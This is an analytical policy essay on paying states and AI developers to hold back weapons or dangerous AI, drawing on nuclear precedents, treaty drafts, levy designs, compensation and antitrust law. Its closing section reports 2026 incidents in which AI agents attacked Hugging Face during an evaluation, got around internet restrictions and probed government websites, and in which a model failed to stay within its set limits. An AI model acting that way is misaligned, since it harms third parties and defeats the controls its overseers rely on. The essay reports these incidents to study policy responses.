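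Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Many Ukrainians and some foreign observers conclude that Ukraine traded away its nuclear weapons, the only thing that could have deterred Russia. The political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted this danger in 1993, when he argued that Ukraine should keep its arsenal. On this view, any state that gives up a decisive military technology for a written promise is making a mistake.

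On the opposing reading, Ukraine was reasonably compensated, because it never had a working deterrent and couldn't realistically have built one. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and the warheads needed maintenance that Russian factories provided. To keep them usable, Ukraine would have had to build its own control system and weapons industry during an economic collapse. It would probably have lost Western aid and might have provoked a Russian attack before it finished.

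The second reading seems stronger as a judgement of Ukraine's choices in 1994. But other governments may still accept the first, which would make them harder to persuade with payments. Russia supplied the fuel while Ukraine still had warheads to withhold, and broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders long after the warheads were gone. A state that gave up a powerful AI system in return for protection would have good reason to demand a military alliance, or to keep part of the system until the protection was in place.

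### Weapons uranium sold to power stations

Russia could recover the cost of Ukraine's fuel by selling the uranium from the warheads. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russia, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russian plants diluted it to the enrichment level used in power stations before shipping it. By the last delivery, in December 2013, Russia had earned about $17 billion, or $34 million for each tonne of highly enriched uranium.

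American electricity customers paid most of that. A company called USEC, which the US government owned until 1998, bought the fuel and resold it to power companies, which needed fuel anyway. For much of the period it supplied about half the fuel for American reactors. Congress therefore didn't have to find most of the money every year, as it had to for North Korea's oil.

The commercial arrangement caused problems. USEC also produced enriched uranium, which competed with the Russian fuel. Low prices and trade restrictions left Russia unable to sell some of the natural uranium it received under the deal. Russia held back deliveries, and Congress provided $325 million in the late 1990s to buy the unsold uranium and rescue the agreement.

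American monitors visited the Russian plants several times a year, and instruments on the pipes measured the uranium as it was diluted. Russian monitors could check that the Americans used it for fuel. The Americans didn't watch Russia take the warheads apart, so they couldn't be sure that a particular batch came from a weapon rather than a storeroom. That mattered less than it might have, because uranium from either source could go into a bomb.

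The purchase provides little evidence about whether money can persuade a state to give up weapons it wants, because Russia was already reducing its arsenal, needed cash and kept hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The purchase mainly made those reductions harder to reverse and removed material that someone might have stolen.

### Dividing an exchange into steps

Suppose a state values its weapons programme at 10 and would give it up for a payment of 12. If the buyer pays everything first, the state can keep both the money and the weapons, and if the state disarms first, the buyer can refuse to pay. If they split the exchange into ten equal rounds, the state would give up 1 and receive 1.2 in each, so neither side would risk much at once.

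If the buyer pays first in each round, a state that cheats in the third round gains 1 by keeping that part of its programme. It loses a profit of 0.2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, or 1.4 in total, so it does better to keep to the deal. In the last round it has no later profit to lose. The buyer can protect itself by paying only after an inspection, but then the state has to trust the buyer to pay the final 1.2. An outside body could hold that money until inspectors confirmed the handover.

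Warheads and uranium are easy to exchange in stages because people can count or weigh them. This is harder with a reactor, because one that is 35% complete generates no electricity. In September 2005 North Korea insisted on receiving its reactors before it dismantled its nuclear programme, while the United States refused even to discuss reactors until the dismantling was complete. Chang describes both positions as firm.

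A state could hand over its AI chips in batches, but it could not hand over its engineers' knowledge or every hidden copy of a model. A deal might therefore have to pay for the chips in stages and assume that the state kept the knowledge and the models. If a small remaining stock of chips were enough to run a dangerous model, the last batch would matter far more than the first, so equal payments for each batch would be a poor fit.

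### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's general bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a standing version of these deals, open to almost every country. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections. In return, they get a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

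Developing countries have long complained that their obligations are binding while the benefits are small and voluntary. The IAEA's members must pay assessed contributions towards inspections, but their contributions to its technical cooperation fund are voluntary. The target for the fund has been around €90 million a year in recent years. Divided among about 150 countries, that is €600,000 each, which might pay for some cancer-treatment equipment or training but not for a power station.

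Countries outside the treaty can sometimes get its benefits. India never joined and has tested nuclear weapons, yet in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from their ban on selling reactors and fuel to countries without full inspections. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules were stricter, since a non-member had to show that it was obeying the limits before it could trade.

However, most members probably didn't join for the technical aid. If a country and its neighbours all forgo nuclear weapons, each avoids an expensive arms race, which is worth far more than €600,000 a year. American military alliances gave Germany, Japan and others another reason to forgo them. Small payments can therefore be enough for states that already prefer mutual restraint. They did little to persuade India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which left.

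Peaceful technology can also be a risky form of payment. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Some may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, so the aid may not explain the whole difference. Some proposals for an AI agreement modelled on the treaty would reward members with advanced chips, which could create a similar danger. Renting members time on computers in another country would be safer, because the host could cut off access, much as foreign suppliers could have withheld fuel from North Korea's new reactors.

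## Proposals to compensate those who hold back AI

Several proposals for an AI agreement copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty's general bargain. States that accept limits on dangerous AI would get access to advanced chips or a share of the benefits of AI. Money plays a small part in these proposals, and two of the most detailed include no payment to states or developers for holding back, although one would compensate some chip owners.

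### Who pays under the treaty drafts

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race towards AI that outperforms people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, somewhat less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared building that inspectors can enter.

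The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and pay for its regular budget. The council would have to adopt that budget by consensus, so either government could leave the inspectors without money.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have charged every member on a scale derived from the United Nations' dues. On the UN scale for 2025–2027, the United States owes 22% and China about 20%. If the new body cost $500 million a year, the two countries would together pay about $210 million under the earlier version, before any floor or ceiling on dues, and the whole $500 million under the later one. The earlier version also let members give extra money for safety research, but because this was voluntary, members could free ride on others' contributions,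 which a levy would prevent.

Scher and colleagues do not propose paying states to stay out of the AI race. That fits their view of the danger, because a state that expects a system to destroy it has nothing to gain by building one. Suppose a state would gain 6 from a system that works and lose 100 from one that escapes control. If the state puts the chance of losing control at 10%, it expects to lose 4.6 by building and will hold back without payment. At 1%, it expects to gain 4.9 and would want at least that much to hold back. It expects to gain from building only if it puts the chance below about 5.7%.

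Payments therefore matter most for governments that think the danger is small, which also have the least reason to contribute to a fund. Scher and colleagues propose dealing with these governments mainly through threats, first of sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, of cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters without compensation.

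*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty. Government safety institutes would test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and if they found the risk unacceptable, a state would have to make the developer pause. The proposed terms include no budget and no compensation for a pause, so the developer would bear the cost, as a drug company does when a regulator rejects its drug. The paper considers joint research, benefit sharing and trade as ways to attract states, and finds the last two most promising.

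### Permission to buy chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips as the main incentive. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified the state's regulation of frontier AI. Governments could apply the same rule at home, letting only companies that accept oversight build up large stocks of chips.

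Such a rule is more practical for chips than for nuclear equipment. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers of each type of item that the nuclear suppliers control.

Scher and colleagues would also let members trade chips freely under monitoring and presume against any sale to outsiders. Both proposals offer permission to buy chips as the reward, but the buyer still has to pay for them. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of an H100 at about $31,000, so 10,000 of them would cost roughly $310 million. For a country that can already buy chips, the offer amounts to a threat to stop selling them.

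Benefit sharing can go further and provide chips, computing time or finished models that someone else pays for. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by Claire Dennis and others that this may also appeal to the leading AI states, because it could increase their companies' share of the world market. That makes these states more likely to offer it, though a poor country may end up dependent on one foreign supplier.

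The donors would want to share the use of AI without helping others train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. A host could therefore link the chips with slow cables, so that a ministry of health could run existing models on them but couldn't easily train a large new one. The safeguard would stop working if researchers found a good way to train over slow connections, which is one reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research.

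A levy could fund a fairly generous offer of this kind. Renting 1,000 H100s for each of 100 countries at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $1.75 billion a year, roughly half of what a 1% charge on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise.

States without frontier AI would give up little in return, since most couldn't afford to train a leading model. Belfield expects the largest training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars soon. The fund would mainly pay these states to help with enforcement, such as by reporting chip imports and refusing to host secret data centres. This could be worth the price, because one country willing to host any banned project could undo the restraint of all the others.

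### The price of a three-month delay

Frontier developers would have much larger claims. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion might expect a new model to raise that to $60 billion. If it waited three months, it would forgo a quarter of the extra $20 billion, or $5 billion. That one delay would cost more than the roughly $3.6 billion the 1% charge would raise in a year.

The company's actual loss could be smaller because it avoids the cost of serving the extra customers. If that cost is 40 cents per dollar of sales, its lost profit is $3 billion. The company may also recover much of that profit later, if a model that goes on sale three months late stays on sale three months longer before its successor replaces it.

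A company loses more from a delay if its customers switch to a rival. If customers who spend $4 billion a year leave during the delay and don't return, the company keeps losing that revenue every year. No auditor could predict how many customers would leave.

A delay costs each leading company less if they all observe it together. Suppose four companies each expect an extra $20 billion a year from releasing a model alone, of which $12 billion would come from the other three companies' customers. If all four released at once, those $12 billion gains would cancel out and each company would add $8 billion. A joint delay of three months would cost each company $2 billion in revenue, or $8 billion in all. If each company instead claimed compensation based on its own forecast for releasing alone, the claims would be $5 billion each, or $20 billion in all.

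Even $8 billion is more than twice what the 1% charge would raise in a year. A government would need to charge about 2.2% to compensate the four companies in full for one such delay a year, and that would leave nothing for research.

Companies also have a weaker case for payment than states do, because a government can require its own companies to pass a safety test before they release a model, and doesn't have to pay the ones that fail. Compensation might still help such a law pass. A government might also want to use compensation to stop a foreign developer that it can't regulate, though it would then be bargaining with another state.

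### Idle chips and idle researchers

Scher and colleagues describe a compensation programme only for chip owners. Governments could buy the chips, or owners could keep ownership and use the chips remotely while they are housed in a monitored building, perhaps with cheap electricity as an inducement. Governments might also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody could secretly repair them.

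Compensation is meant to help authorities find the chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to locate large data centres from satellite images and power lines, so they consider compensation most useful for bringing in clusters of 16 to 100 chips that authorities might otherwise miss.

Compensating those who hold back AI is much like a gun buyback, which Australia once funded with a levy. After a mass shooting in 1996, its government banned many types of rifle and shotgun and bought about 650,000 guns from their owners. To pay for this, it raised the Medicare levy, a charge on income that helps fund health care, by 0.2 percentage points for one year. The increase was easier to defend because the programme had a clear end, whereas payments for restraint in AI might have to continue for decades.

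American law would probably compensate chip owners more readily than developers. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so the owner of seized chips would have a strong claim. Scher and colleagues suggest taking chips in this way to bring them together in the United States. Courts award compensation much less readily when a rule only makes property less profitable, so a developer that couldn't release a dangerous model would probably have a weak claim. It is less clear what a court would award an owner who kept the chips but had to switch them off.

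Under the draft, most chips would keep running existing models, so chip owners would lose only part of their income. They would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify, and the draft sets no payment for that.

An owner who rents out an H100 at $2 an hour all year earns $17,520. Switching it off saves about $500 of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, so the owner loses about $17,000. With $3.6 billion, a fund could compensate owners for keeping roughly 210,000 such chips idle for a year, which is about as many as two very large clusters contain. Buying the chips at $31,000 each would be cheaper if the restriction lasted longer than about 22 months, and it would also prevent owners from asking for more money each year.

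The agreement would also hurt chipmakers. Its council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, and the draft offers manufacturers no compensation. At Nvidia's recent pace of sales, a 10% cut would cost the company about $36 billion a year in revenue, ten times what the 1% charge would raise. The fund's income from chip sales would fall just as the restrictions gave more people a reason to claim compensation.

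Researchers are easier to compensate. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, many of whom could lose their jobs under the agreement. They cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which has paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research since 1994. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, but only a few hundred may be critical to building the most advanced models. The same money could pay them to do safety research, which a shared fund would be meant to support anyway.

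### Charging everyone and returning the money

A fund could avoid judging claims one by one if it charged for all compute and then returned the money in fixed shares. Each state would pay for what it used and receive the same percentage of the total whatever it did:

net payment to a state = charge per unit × (its share × total compute used − its own use)

The table shows three states that use 100 units of compute between them, at a charge of $100 million a unit.

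| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of compute used | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Charge paid | $7 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Fixed share of the rebate | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Rebate received | $3 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| Net result | –$4 billion | +$1 billion | +$3 billion |

State C gains $3 billion without having to persuade anyone that it had planned a dangerous system. If it built a data centre that used another 10 units, it would pay $1 billion more and get back only $400 million of that, so it has a reason to hold back whatever its plans were. Nobody has to forecast what it would otherwise have done, so it can't inflate a baseline as forest countries could.

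State A would lose $4 billion and could refuse to join. To avoid this, the negotiators could base each state's share of the rebate on its current use, so that no state gained or lost at the start. State A would then get 70% of every rebate. If it later cut its use by 10 units, it would save $1 billion in charges but lose $700 million of its rebate, so the state with the most compute would gain little by cutting back.

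Charging companies and paying the rebate to their governments would largely solve this. Each company would pay the full charge on every unit of compute it used, while the state would still get most of the money back. But each state's share of the rebate has to stay fixed, because if it followed each year's use, a state could raise its rebate by using more compute.

Fixed rebates still wouldn't stop a particular dangerous project. At a rate of 1%, a developer that gives up a training run worth $1 billion in compute saves $10 million in levies. If it expected the run to earn a profit of $3 billion, the rate would have to reach 300% to deter it. A levy that high would also force hospitals and weather forecasters to stop using AI. A charge with rebates could reward countries that use little compute, but governments would still need a separate limit on dangerous runs.

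Rebates don't guarantee public support. Canada returned most of the revenue from its consumer carbon charge to households, and its budget office found that most of them got back more than they paid, counting only the charge and the rebate. The charge was still so unpopular that the government ended it in 2025.

### False claims, new entrants and secret breaches

Any scheme that pays for a specific delay has to establish that the developer would otherwise have gone ahead, and only the developer knows whether its model was ready. An auditor could look for signed customer contracts or servers reserved for the launch, but a company hoping for $5 billion in compensation could afford to arrange both.

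An auction might lower the price of compensating developers for restraint. In 2020 Germany let owners of coal-fired power stations bid for payments to stop burning coal, and the regulator accepted the lowest bids. The ceiling was €165,000 per megawatt, but the winners received about €66,000 on average. The owners had to compete, and a regulator can easily tell whether a power station is burning coal. An auction among four AI developers would be much less competitive, since each would know that the fund needed all of them to stop.

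Payments could also attract new companies. Suppose a start-up can build a model capable enough to worry regulators for $1 billion, and investors think there is a 30% chance that the fund will pay $5 billion to keep it off the market. The expected payment is $1.5 billion, so the start-up is worth financing even if it never sells anything. This is worse than a sham programme because it would create another dangerous model as well as waste the fund's money.

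A cut-off date like the Multilateral Fund's would exclude such start-ups from compensation, but it would have to be combined with a ban on their models. Otherwise the fund would pay today's leading companies to wait while newer ones had no reason to stop.

Paying the companies that created the danger is also somewhat unfair, because a more careful company that never started gets nothing. A fund could reduce this unfairness by paying only the proven costs of stopping, not the profit the company had hoped for. The company would then have little reason to accept unless the government could also order it to stop.

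Secret breaches would be hard to deter with money alone. Suppose the fund pays a developer $5 billion at the end of the quarter if inspectors find nothing, and secretly using the model is worth $2 billion to the developer. The developer expects to gain more by cheating unless the chance of detection is above 40%. Paying in stages, which worked when Ukraine gave up its nuclear warheads, helps only if a breach takes long enough for someone to notice it.

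Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to reach their limit of 10^24 operations, but a cluster of 100,000 would take less than three hours. Their draft gives a state up to 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, so a large cluster could pass the limit before they enter. They therefore want inspectors or instruments permanently in the large data centres and rely on surprise visits mainly to find hidden ones.

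Employees may be the best source of information about what a developer does in secret. Scher and colleagues propose protection and asylum for people who report a breach. They also consider financial rewards, which they warn other countries may see as payment for disloyalty. But a $50 million reward would be only 1% of the $5 billion payment that the fund was trying to protect.

Even honest compliance may do little if the contract covers the wrong activity. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Delaying a public release would not have prevented the attack, so a useful contract would also have to cover training and internal use.

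### When paying a rival to wait is illegal

Competition law would be an obstacle if AI companies paid one another to hold back. Drug companies have made similar deals. The owner of a patented drug sues a company that plans to sell a cheap copy, then settles by paying that company to stay off the market for several years. The two companies share the profits from the high prices that patients pay.

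In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that such a payment can break competition law even if the patent might have kept the copy off the market anyway. The Court treated a large payment with no good explanation as a warning sign. The same year, the European Commission fined the Danish company Lundbeck €93.8 million for paying competitors to delay copies of an antidepressant. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2021.

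An AI company could use safety as an excuse for the same kind of deal. Suppose the leading developer makes a profit of $10 billion a year while it alone has the best model. If a rival released an equally good one, the leader's profit would fall to $5 billion and the rival would make $3 billion. The leader could instead pay the rival $4 billion a year to wait, even if the rival's model were safe. Each company would make $1 billion more than under competition, while customers would pay higher prices and have fewer models to choose from.

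A public fund would be legally safer if a statute set the payments and officials decided who qualified, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves. Governments can also protect companies that cooperate under official supervision, as the United States did for suppliers of medical equipment during the coronavirus pandemic. But an American exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission, so companies that sell worldwide would need similar protection elsewhere.

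The drug cases also suggest that payments should be triggered by a failed safety test, never by the launch of a competing product, and shouldn't exceed the proven cost of waiting. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum would be a poor choice to run the fund, because its members would decide which of their rivals to pay.

### The unpaid pauses of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies held back without compensation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first of the company's pauses after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

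OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use in which they operate software tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

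OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In those tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

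These decisions show that companies sometimes hold back even at some cost. In the earlier example, a two-week delay would forgo about $770 million in revenue. But OpenAI's commercial interest was unusually well aligned with public safety. An agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product, and one that attacks another company can bring lawsuits and new regulation. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, its best public model.

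A company would find it harder to hold back a model that works well, would earn billions and is dangerous mainly to other people. None of the 2026 pauses clearly involved such a model, and most of those with a known length lasted only weeks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Paying Anthropic to pause might cover its lost sales, but its competitors would still be catching up. A rule that bound all of them would address that concern more directly.

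A compensation fund might even have made the voluntary pauses less common. OpenAI could have claimed $5 billion for shelving a release that its own tests had already ruled out, and another company might have waited for an offer before pausing. Suppose companies would pause eight times a year for their own reasons, and payments of $1 billion per pause lead to two more. The fund's administrators can't tell which two pauses the payments caused, so the fund pays $10 billion for all ten, or $5 billion for each additional pause.
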